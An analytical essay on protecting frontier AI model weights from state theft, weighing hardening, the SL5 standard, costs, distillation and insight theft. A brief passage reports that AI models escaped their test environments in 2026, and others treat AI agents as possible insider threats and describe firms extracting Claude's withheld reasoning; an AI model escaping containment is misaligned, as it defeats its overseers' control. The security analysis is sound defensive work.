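- Each server contains a small management computer through which administrators can restart or update it remotely. An attacker who takes over the management network can spread across the whole cluster.
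- Every chip, network card and switch runs its own low-level software, and so few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little power to demand better security.
- Existing standards do not protect checkpoints well enough.
- Monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data, and a company may hesitate to stop a training run during an attack because the lost computing time is expensive.
- Standards outside classified work rarely demand enough protection against electromagnetic leaks.

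The foundation's short-term advice fits the step-by-step approach. It recommends that companies start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and write an overlay for AI. They should also treat checkpoint storage and the management network as among their most sensitive systems, and prepare response plans for events such as weight theft or sabotage of a training run. Most of this needs no new invention. The exception is the first gap, where the chip network has no place for an inspection point.

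NIST has begun to write AI-specific guidance. In July 2026 it published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, a type of system NIST's security guidance already covers. The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, management, and access from outside. The access zone carries more risk than in a supercomputer because it handles requests from the public and brings in outside data. The draft also counts AI agents among possible insiders, since they act on their own with access that a company has given them.

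Several of their recommendations match the measures above. They advise companies to guard the gateways to the outside, log requests and answers, and require human approval for critical actions. They also recommend "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They add that the gateways at some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves.

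The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, so a company cannot yet pass or fail it. It leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to separate work. NIST took comments until 25 September. Its guidance is voluntary, though *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says such documents often end up in government contracts.

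A standard for SL3 could have a more direct effect on hardening, because many companies seem to be working towards that level. RAND is developing one, and NIST's July agenda lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre. SL3 requires at least two independent layers of security, so the standard has to define when layers are independent. Two layers that rely on the same login system, for example, would fail together. Auditors need this definition, and companies need it before they pay for a second layer.

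*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, proposes a standard that would start with current best practice and add levels until it protects against advanced states. The paper, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on 21 experts. The first phase would give customers, insurers and investors a way to compare companies. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich expect private firms to spend too little on security without outside pressure, because some of the harm from a theft falls on national security and other companies rather than on the firm.

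### Does hardening add up to SL5?

The same report contains an argument against relying on hardening alone. Security features are simpler and cheaper to design into a data centre than to add later, and some can't be added later at all. Companies are building data centres at a record rate, so the longer they wait to specify those features, the more data centres will lack them or need expensive retrofits, even if the companies harden everything else.

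A RAND exercise, described in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026), tested the limit of hardening more directly. To protect an AI data centre from a state, a team used STPA, an engineering method that starts from the losses an owner cannot accept and works back to the design. Ordinary security work tends to start from a list of threats and add a control for each. The team removed every step and feature the data centre could do without, and ended with a custom design that runs fixed software, has no networking, tolerates delays, restricts what physically enters and keeps few people on site. Comer and Young concluded that the alternative, a general-purpose system with added controls, has "limited upside".

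Their finding is an engineering judgement in a short set of slides, without measurements to support it, and they had just designed the alternative. The reasoning is still strong. A general-purpose server can run any program, communicate with other machines and accept new devices, and an attacker can use each of these abilities. Added controls watch or restrict them, but many controls are also software with flaws. A server that has no network connection needs no tool to inspect its network traffic. Guo and Tomlinson add that an attacker who alters a machine's low-level start-up software can keep access even after the operating system is completely reinstalled and the hard drive is replaced. A list of permitted programs would probably not detect the change, because it works at a higher level.

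RAND's definitions lead to the same conclusion, because at SL4 and above they rule out relying on general-purpose hardware at critical points. A company that only adds controls to its existing machines can therefore reach SL3 and meet some of the requirements for SL4, but it cannot reach SL5.

Supporters of hardening can reply that the custom design, with its fixed software and no networking, does not suit training or research, which developers need most. It may suit a finished model that answers requests with some delay. RAND's own proposal for highly secure data centres also leaves out training and research. Until somebody designs an equally secure way to train, developers will keep the weights on general-purpose systems with added controls during the months when a new model is most valuable. A "limited" improvement to those systems may therefore prevent more thefts than a very large improvement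 to systems that don't yet hold the weights.

They can also doubt that isolation will work as designed. In 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments, and The Next Web has reported several of these incidents. The escapes suggest that isolation as companies practise it can fail even without an outside attacker. Those environments were far weaker than an SL5 data centre, but people have to set up and maintain both. The basic work of tracking connections, permissions and software would also make a purpose-built site safer.

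This reply is a reason to do the hardening first, but not a reason to delay the longer work. Anthropic's experience since May suggests that a company can do some of both. By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and identified the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun adding them to its working systems. It had not focused on physical protection to match. It planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". This was more optimistic than its position in May, though its doubts then were about isolated networks in general.

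Timing is also a problem for hardening. Anthropic aims to complete its list of improvements by July 2027, but it considers it plausible that AI systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends SL4 for the whole industry once AI reaches that capability. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the list it relies on for near-term security could still be incomplete when such a model arrives, and completing it would not bring the company to SL4.

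## The case for starting the slow work years ahead

Even if every frontier company finished hardening its existing systems next year, none would have the buildings, chips and vetted staff that SL5 requires. People who want to start on those now argue that if the work takes three years, it has to begin three years before it is needed, when nobody can be sure that it will be needed.

### The SL5 Task Force and its draft standard

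The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. Its leaders were Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that hosted the group. Thiergart said in her May 2025 talk, *Security*, that the group had around 40 people. By March 2026 it had a technical track of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Another track, made up of senior security leaders, advised on direction.

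The acknowledgments in the resulting standard name Dane Stuckey, who runs information security at OpenAI, Jason Clinton, his deputy-level counterpart at Anthropic, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people named do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. The list is good evidence that people who defend frontier models helped write the requirements, but it is no evidence that their employers will adopt them.

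Version 0.1 of the standard appeared in March 2026 and went up on a preprint server in May. It covers only requirements with long lead times: constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up an organisation's abilities. A company that met all of them would still not be at SL5, because a complete standard would also need most of the controls in existing high-security frameworks, which the group plans to add in later versions. A company can catch up on many of those controls after the need appears, but it can't make up a year lost on a building or a chip.

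The Task Force wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, has published shorter activation times of three to six months (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*) and one to three months (the staff profile *Lisa Thiergart*). Neither page has a date, so the Task Force could have become less optimistic, or the wording could just be loose. All three figures are design targets, because no company has an SL5 system yet.

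The main user Thiergart and colleagues had in mind was an AI company close to automating its own research. They expect such a company to earn more from what its best model does internally than from selling access to it. That would make SL5 easier to accept, because the standard's isolated network has no connection through which the public could use a model. The same isolation would cost far more for a company that still depended on customers for most of its income. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could serve a model at all at SL5.

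The project has since moved from writing requirements to building. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Security Level 5 is a technology lab that Thiergart founded and runs, and her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies.

### The argument for optionality

Sella Nevo argued for starting early in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written in 2025 for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. If US national security came to depend tomorrow on keeping AI systems from hostile states, he wrote, the country would "still be years away" from being able to do so. RAND's 2024 study, of which he was the first author, had already called for investment "starting today".

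He proposes that government and industry develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Companies could adopt the tools voluntarily, or the government could require them, pay for them, or use them itself on models it receives from companies. He argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to work under SL5 conditions until someone decides that a model warrants it.

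The argument has four premises:

1. Models that a leading state would make a top-priority target may come soon.
2. Some of the defences against such a state take longer to build than the warning anyone will get.
3. A company cannot add those defences to finished buildings and chips.
4. Preparing costs little compared with the harm from being exposed.

A model becomes a top-priority target when a government believes it is worth that priority, even if the model doesn't transform the world or work as well as its developer claims. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy than forecasts of automated research suggest. However, each state has only a short list of such targets, and weapons programmes and foreign ministries are also candidates for it.

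The danger of sabotage would remain even if China had equally good models and no reason to steal American ones. Thiergart argues that each side would have a growing incentive to sabotage the other as research became automated, because a company that lost weeks or months then might never catch up. The claim that it might never catch up is speculative, and she partly concedes this by saying nobody knows how long a recovery could take. The rest of her argument is stronger, because it gives companies a reason to protect their models even when rivals have the same secrets.

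The evidence that the work takes longer than the warning is thin for such an important claim. The standard refers to "years" without giving a schedule for any item. RAND's illustration in 2024 was five years, Nevo proposed a sprint of two to three, and the Task Force's dates imply about the same. These estimates come from people who know the field, and most of them want the work to begin. It is clearer that lower levels take less time. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors and is designed so that a company could add the controls step by step within six to 12 months. A company could plausibly leave SL3 until it saw the need coming and still finish in time, but nobody has made a comparable claim about SL5 for training and research.

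An early start also helps with projects that need no new technology. RAND's secure data centres for finished models don't have to wait for research, but they still take time to design, build and test. RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping so that these centres are ready sooner.

The claim about retrofitting holds best for chips. IAPS's version, that adding features later costs more and is sometimes impossible, is easier to defend than the strongest one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, goes too far when it warns that security "can't be bolted on later". Nevo wants officials to assess existing government and commercial sites for conversion, which would be pointless if conversion never worked. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies could address one weakness in current chips by restricting them to fixed programs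 that the companies have checked in advance, which would not require the chip maker's help. A company that misses one generation of chips can also ask for the feature in the next.

### How much exposure early work removes

Suppose reaching SL5 takes 36 months, with the last six spent switching from normal operations to SL5. A company that starts when the need appears is exposed for 36 months, while one that has already done the first 30 months of work is exposed for six.

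A company that has started the work but not finished it when the need comes is exposed for 36 months minus its head start, and never for less than six months. The benefit of starting now therefore depends on when the need comes.

Thiergart and colleagues cite two forecasts for the start of automated research. OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028, and in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) it named March 2028 as its target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its successor. Anthropic's earliest plausible date is early 2027, at the near end of that range. The SL5 Task Force plans around similar dates. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, MATS's description of a research project under Task Force staff, says the technology will be needed within one to two years.

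AI companies know their own research best, but predicting fast progress helps them attract money and staff. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this would accelerate AI or how severe the risks would be. Research could become largely automated on schedule but speed up only modestly if it had to wait for chips or long experiments. A state might then have less reason to spend its best resources on stealing the model.

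The table applies the 36-month example to work that begins in October 2026. The last two dates illustrate slower progress and are not forecasts.

| Need for SL5 appears | Head start | Exposure if work starts now | Exposure if work starts then |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 (Anthropic's earliest plausible date) | 3 months | 33 months | 36 months |
| January 2028 (the later end of Amodei's range) | 15 months | 21 months | 36 months |
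| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | 17 months | 19 months | 36 months |
| April 2029 | 30 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| January 2035 | 99 months | 6 months | 36 months |

Under the fastest forecast, starting now removes only three months of exposure. The company would probably do more good by spending the same money on reducing the number of copies of the weights and requiring two-person approval, both of which it can have working by January. Starting now helps most if the need appears in 2029 or later. If it appears in 2035, the preparations will have been ready for almost six years, and some of them will have aged badly.

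The case for long-lead work is therefore weaker for readers who give the fast forecasts the most weight than for those who expect automated research around 2029 or 2030. The Task Force's leaders know this. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the default path, automated research will arrive before SL5, and Thiergart told her audience in 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late". She said companies might still be ready in time if they tried very hard, and could in any case make attacks much more expensive.

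If SL5 takes longer, such as the 60 months RAND used as an illustration, work that begins now brings the full benefit only if the need appears after April 2031. If the need appears on OpenAI's target date, the company would be exposed for 43 months instead of 60.

The six months begin only when managers decide to switch to SL5. Testing may take weeks to reveal that a new model has an important ability, and managers would then have to accept slower research just when competitors are closest. If they hesitate for half a year, the prepared company is exposed for 12 months and the unprepared one for 42. Preparation still saves 30 months, but the delay doubles the prepared company's exposure. The company could avoid this by deciding in advance which test results will trigger the switch. Thiergart and colleagues leave those thresholds to each company.

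### What it costs to be ready

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is modest compared with the industry's spending. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027, and $30 billion would be 3 percent of that.

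Delays could add a lot to the cost of securing a data centre. Modelling by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that starting up a year late costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. If that loss is proportional to the site's size and the length of the delay, security work that delays a one-gigawatt site by six months costs about $2.5 billion, excluding the work itself. Companies racing to open data centres will feel this cost more than the price of the materials.

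Nevo's claim that an option does not slow progress is true of designs, prototypes and research, but less obviously true of everything a six-month switch requires. To move that fast, a company must already have most of the building finished, suitable chips installed and enough staff vetted when it decides to switch. It can use the site for ordinary work until then, but it has already paid for it. "Optionality" can therefore mean buying plans that shorten a later construction project or buying a nearly complete facility, which are very different purchases.

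Whether the larger purchase makes sense depends on how likely the need is and how much harm a theft would do. A rough calculation shows how these inputs interact. Its starting values are invented, except for the cost, which falls within Nevo's range.

- Preparing costs $30 billion, whether a company does it early or late.
- There is a 30 percent chance that the need for SL5 ever appears.
- Without SL5, a state has a 2 percent chance of stealing the model in any month. SL5 cuts this to 0.5 percent.
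- If the need appears, the company is exposed for six months with preparation and 36 without it.

Over the 36 months after the need appears, the unprepared company has a 52 percent chance of a theft (1 − 0.98^36), and the prepared company has a 24 percent chance (1 − (0.98^6 × 0.995^30)). Preparation therefore lowers the chance by 28 percentage points in the cases where anyone needs SL5. Those are 30 percent of all cases, so the expected reduction is 8.4 points.

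A company that waits would also spend the $30 billion if the need appeared. Preparing early costs extra only if the need never appears, which has a 70 percent chance, so the expected extra cost is $21 billion. Dividing this by the 8.4 percentage points gives about $250 billion. Early preparation is worth the money if a theft would do more harm than that.

The next table changes one starting value at a time. The last column assumes that a theft would do $1 trillion of harm.

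| Change | Harm at which preparing pays | Prepare early? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 billion | Yes |
| 70 percent chance of need | $46 billion | Yes |
| 5 percent chance of need | $2.0 trillion | No |
| Theft risk of 0.2 percent a month without SL5, 0.05 percent with it | $1.6 trillion | No |
| SL5 cuts the risk by a quarter instead of three quarters | $880 billion | Barely |
| Work begins three months before the need | $3.1 trillion | No |
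| Preparing costs $3 billion | $25 billion | Yes |

Any one of three doubts is enough to reverse the case for starting early: doubt that the need will ever come, that a state would be likely to succeed against a well-hardened company, or that enough time is left for an early start to matter. Doubt about whether SL5 works makes the expected benefit of starting early roughly equal to its cost. The price also matters, but mainly to people who think a theft would do tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in harm.

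Of the inputs, people disagree most about the harm, which also differs between a company and its country. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system to use in wartime, which does the developer no harm in peacetime. If a theft did $1 trillion of harm and the developer bore a tenth of it, then with the starting values above, the developer should wait, but its government should want it to prepare.

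The smaller purchase remains worthwhile under much greater doubt. If spending $1 billion on designs, prototypes and chip features cut the time to SL5 from 36 months to 24, it would pay for itself at a harm of about $24 billion, with the other starting values again unchanged. Fist and colleagues propose a useful test for such preparations: they should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. A tested design for an isolated training site meets this test, as does a chip feature that customers with confidential data would pay for anyway, but a finished SL5 campus that nobody needs does not.

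Nevo similarly proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train them, and moving to full-scale construction only after the pilots have worked. The pilots would also give some early protection. If a company discovered after training that a model was critical to national security, it could move the model into a pilot site in an emergency. This would help even if the faster forecasts proved right, provided the pilots existed by then.

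### Designs that may be out of date

A company that fixes its design in 2026 has to guess how developers will train and use models in 2029, and that guess could be wrong. For example, the standard requires each weight enclave, the isolated part of the network that holds the weights, to be inside a single building, and large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. If the best models of 2029 need more computing power than one site can supply, a company that built to this design will have spent heavily on a building where it cannot train them.

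Other parts depend on assumptions that may not stay true. The standard's limit on outgoing data works only if a model's weights are much larger than the results that researchers need to take out. The standard also leaves open how much electromagnetic shielding the equipment needs and whether suitable chips will be available in time. Some of these questions affect walls and wiring, so a company that builds before it has the answers may have to rebuild.

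Supporters can reply that much of the work, such as building thick walls, training a guard force and having staff practise working without an internet connection, will still be useful if the design of AI models changes. Companies can also spend last on the parts most likely to change. Thiergart's main design principle, to make systems radically simpler, should leave fewer parts that can go out of date.

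In the earlier calculation, preparing early is worth the money if the harm would be at least $250 billion. If half of the early spending turns out to be useless when the need appears, that threshold rises to about $305 billion. If the company must also spend another 12 months rebuilding, it rises to about $560 billion. Because the delay raises the threshold much more than the wasted spending does, a design that the company can change quickly may be worth more than a slightly stronger one that it can't.

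### Whether AI will do the work faster

If AI systems soon do much of the work of security engineers, a company that waits might complete in months what would take years today. There is already evidence for part of this. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to fix 271 security flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

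These figures come from a programme that Anthropic runs for selected partners, so they describe a favourable setting. They still matter because stockpiled zero-days make the strongest attackers dangerous. A state with 50 zero-days loses one each time a defender finds and fixes one of those flaws, so a search on this scale could undo years of collecting.

AI could go further and remove whole classes of flaw, rather than patching flaws one at a time. Nevo wants DARPA, the American defence research agency, to expand its work on rewriting old software automatically. That work includes a programme to translate code from C, a language in which memory errors are common, into Rust, which prevents most of them. He also wants more formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Both methods have long been too laborious for ordinary companies, and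 some AI companies have up to billions of lines of code. Models could make these methods practical if they can do most of the labour. However, a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify, and it assumes that the hardware behaves correctly.

Faster software work may not bring SL5 forward at all. Suppose a company needs 24 months to rewrite its critical software and 36 months to build a secure site, and does both at once. If AI cuts the rewriting to six months, the project still takes 36 months. The long-lead measures in the standard are mostly physical or organisational, and automating coding does not build the site, manufacture chips or reveal whether a new employee is working for a foreign intelligence service. AI may speed up chip design and the review of background checks, but no published schedule indicates by how much.

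Defenders also tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers. Nevo points out that an attacker can immediately use a new AI tool to exploit existing weaknesses, while a defender has to evaluate it, get approval, coordinate with others and install the result on critical systems. A flaw that a model finds remains exploitable until the software's maker fixes it and every user installs the fix.

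Waiting for better AI also puts the work in a bad order, because a model that could design and check most of an SL5 system would probably be close to needing one itself. The company would be exposed while the model did the work, and would rely for its defences on a system that Thiergart and colleagues treat as a possible insider threat. A company can avoid much of this by using today's weaker models on the software now, while people work on the buildings and chips.

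## The case against building defences on this scale

Some people accept that a state could steal a frontier model but think spending tens of billions of dollars to prevent this would be a mistake. They argue that a rival can get most of what it wants without the weights, that a determined state would get the weights anyway, and that the defences would do more harm, by slowing research and reducing openness, than they would prevent.

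### Getting a model's abilities without its weights

A rival has ways to get a frontier model's capabilities without stealing its weights. It can distil the public version, steal the ideas behind the model, or wait for somebody to release an equally good model with downloadable weights. If these methods work well enough, even protecting the weights perfectly would do little to hold the rival back.

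Distillation is the best documented of these. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

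Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger figures. The daily averages below are its totals divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (more than) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
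| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast. An earlier figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, comes from a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers. It overlaps the count in the table, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

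Several of these companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers. A model trained on this reasoning can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic withholds the full text and returns a coded reference, which its servers use to look up the reasoning if the conversation continues. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in new conversations.

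All of these counts come from the company that says it was wronged, and they measure requests, not what the other companies learned from them. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges, but it has not published the results. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and saying it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. They give no measurements either. Their advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, which cannot be right because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year.

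Even if distillation is less useful than the agencies believe, it will be hard to stop. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Students, professors and programmers pay for most of the same services that the AI companies use, and some resellers sell records of their customers' exchanges as training data. Uren thinks the US government's short-lived export controls on two Anthropic models probably would have prevented distillation, but only by preventing everyone from using the models.

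Algorithmic insights may be an even better target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year behind a competitor's needs almost three times as much computing power to match it, and stealing a year's insights would remove the difference. Such a theft would be especially valuable to a country short of chips.

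Insights are also easier to steal than weights. At a RAND workshop in May 2025 and in later interviews, 20 experts helped identify 44 ways to steal them. Six of these are not on RAND's list for weights, including drawing a researcher out in conversation, recruiting a former employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought that even amateurs could succeed with several of the 44, such as using exposed passwords or tricking staff. Participants said that some of the field's most important ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

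The best reply is that none of these substitutes gives a rival the model itself, ready to run. A company that distils a model has to wait for its release, collect its answers and train another model, which will only approximate the original. An insight can improve every later generation of models, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but only if a rival has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

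Distillation also requires access to the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. It could have missed some, but a reseller cannot easily supply a model that the public cannot sign up for. If developers keep their best models for internal use, as the SL5 standard predicts, the public models that rivals can distil may fall well behind the internal models worth stealing.

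Stopping distillation would make theft more attractive. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up because of its safeguards and turned to models with weaker ones. A state that ran out of less protected models would have more reason to steal the weights. It is unclear how often safeguards work this well, since the American agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable to train its Kimi K3 model.

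Finally, weights are easier to guard than insights, and IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because of their size. A company may therefore prevent more losses per dollar by protecting weights, even if insights are more valuable.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A rival can wait for an open model of equal quality without spying or breaking any rules, so the value of stealing weights depends on how long the wait would be. Suppose a developer finishes a closed model three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after release. Stealing the finished weights would then put the rival ahead by at most seven months. Both numbers are assumptions, and the real lag differs between fields such as coding and biology.

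A thief who copies the weights on the day training ends then has seven months with a model that nobody else outside the company can run. Copying them on release day gives the thief four months, and copying them two months later gives two. Working out the architecture and setting up the model uses up some of that time. The thief's lead also shrinks as open models improve, so a thief who starts four months ahead of the best open model on release day is only two months ahead two months later.

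Security can do only so much about misuse, for the same reason. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and anyone can download an equally capable one seven months after it is finished, even the best imaginable protection delays that misuse by only seven months. The delay is useful if governments and software makers use it to prepare, but it is a modest return on $30 billion.

Open models may take longer to catch up with the models that matter most. If open developers owe much of their progress to distilling public models, they will fall further behind a model they can't query. They may also stop publishing their weights once a model becomes strategically important. A stolen copy also keeps some uses after open models have caught up with it. If foreign companies or ministries rely on that exact model, the state that stole it can search in private for inputs that make it misbehave.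 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

The answer changes most for a model that automates AI research, because the thief can use it to build better models. If such a model tripled the speed of the thief's research, and open models matched it after seven months, the thief would make 21 months of progress in that time instead of seven. It would keep that 14-month gain even after everyone else had the same tool, whereas the advantage from stealing an ordinary model would be gone by then.

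This result depends heavily on the chips available for experiments. If a shortage of chips limits the speed-up to 1.5 times, the thief makes 10.5 months of progress in seven months, and the gain falls from 14 months to 3.5.

Running the model takes fewer chips than that work does. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which fit into 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Four servers with eight such chips each would hold one copy and leave some memory for processing requests. DeepSeek's head reportedly said he could get 16,000 chips. If they had that much memory, they would run 500 copies at 32 chips per copy, and each copy can handle many requests at once. A state that wants the model for a team of hackers or intelligence analysts could manage with a small fraction of these chips. To overtake the developer, it would also need enough chips for the copies' experiments, and the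 developer probably has far more.

A shortage of chips also limits the substitutes for stealing weights, such as distillation. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for one of its models, but that figure left out earlier research and, according to the American agencies, the cost of distilled data. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The shortage may therefore also favour theft over distillation.

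### Whether any defence would hold

Sceptics with experience of formal security work argue that nothing is completely secure against a state, and that no realistic set of measures will protect a file in daily use for two years against a top-priority operation. They say RAND's measures do not address many ordinary methods of espionage. They also distrust numbered security levels, because these tend to treat security as enforcing a policy. A company could enforce its policy perfectly and still lose the weights through something the policy did not cover.

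IAPS favours more security, but it notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, which is some evidence for this view. However, a typical government system holds documents that many people have to read, while almost nobody needs to read a weight file, and a thief has to remove nearly all of it for the copy to be useful. Government breaches are therefore a reason not to be overconfident about protecting weights, but they don't show how likely a theft of weights would be.

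The strength of the sceptics' case depends on whether they mean that a defence cannot work or that it will probably fail within a certain time. SL5 by definition allows for some successful attacks, so showing that perfect security is impossible is not an argument against it. A more useful goal is an 80 to 90 percent chance that a state's top-priority attempt to steal the weights fails over two years. Supporters think SL5 could roughly achieve this, while sceptics think the only way to achieve it is not to create the model.

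The table converts four such estimates into shorter periods, assuming the risk is the same every month. The seven-month and four-month periods come from the earlier example, in which an open model catches up seven months after the frontier model finishes training and four months after its release.

| Chance of holding for two years | Chance of theft in any month | Chance of holding for seven months | Chance of holding for four months |
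|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 97% | 98% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 94% | 96% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 82% | 89% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 63% | 76% |

A defence that has only a 20 percent chance of lasting two years still has a better than even chance of protecting a model for the seven months in which it is most worth stealing. So even if the sceptics are right about the two years, it doesn't follow that the defence is useless. The theft of a model that automates research has lasting effects, so delaying it by even a few months could be important.

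Assuming a constant risk makes the defender's chances look better than they are. A state that has already broken in can stay hidden, as Salt Typhoon's operators did for years, and copy each new model as the company finishes it, without having to break in again. Until somebody finds the intruder, the chance of protecting the next model is close to zero, however short the period is.

Neither side has evidence for its percentages. No company has run an SL5 system, and the states able to test one seriously would not publish the results. The earlier estimate of whether early preparation is worth its cost used an assumption in line with the optimists' view, a 0.5 percent monthly risk under SL5, which means an 89 percent chance that the defences hold for two years.

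The sceptics also expect that companies will never adopt the measures SL5 requires, above all complete isolation and control of the supply chain. In their experience, an organisation asks for a high level of assurance, hears what it would take, refuses, and then installs something weaker and calls it equivalent. Anthropic's decision in 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers resembles this pattern, though the company disclosed the change. But security staff from frontier companies helped to write the SL5 standard, and some of those companies are working on prototypes. The sceptics' prediction will be hard to judge until a company has to choose between isolating its systems and keeping up with a competitor's next release.

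People who expect theft to succeed can work on limiting the harm instead. Governments could assume that hostile states will have any frontier model soon after it exists, and prepare before its training finishes. For example, they could fix software flaws and strengthen defences against disease. Much of this work would be useful anyway, since open models will reach the same abilities later. Such preparation does little about a stolen model that automates research, because the harm comes from the thief's faster progress. Companies may also be reluctant to plan for theft, since they would have to admit that their protections will probably fail.

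### The price in research speed and openness

Security on this scale also changes how researchers work, and some critics think this does more harm than a theft would. AI research depends on people trying many ideas quickly and sharing what they find. Rules that slow this down could make a company lose the lead it is trying to protect.

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, give the clearest account of these costs. They protect algorithmic insights against the same five grades of attacker. Each level adds measures to those of the level below and of the matching level for weights. The central method is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the knowledge they need. The last column gives the judgement of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

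| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on important machines; private test versions of models | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of members; no personal devices for research; automated monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
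| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; limits on foreign travel; reviews of publications and social media | Likely to reshape the organisation |
| ISL5 | No one works in two top compartments; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site | Severe limits, with no exceptions when systems fail |

The restriction on working in two compartments is particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine insights from several areas. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force acknowledged in *Security* that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and that the industry has to keep innovating at a competitive pace. She wants new methods that protect secrets without such compartmentalisation, but has not shown that they exist.

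No study appears to have measured how much these defences slow AI research. The effects in the table come from expert opinion, as does Thiergart's remark. The experts RAND consulted, whether they called for strong security or stressed its expense, mostly agreed that it would be expensive and that it was needed to stop states. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the expense in a particular company. Some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding were worth the money, while most people from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states.

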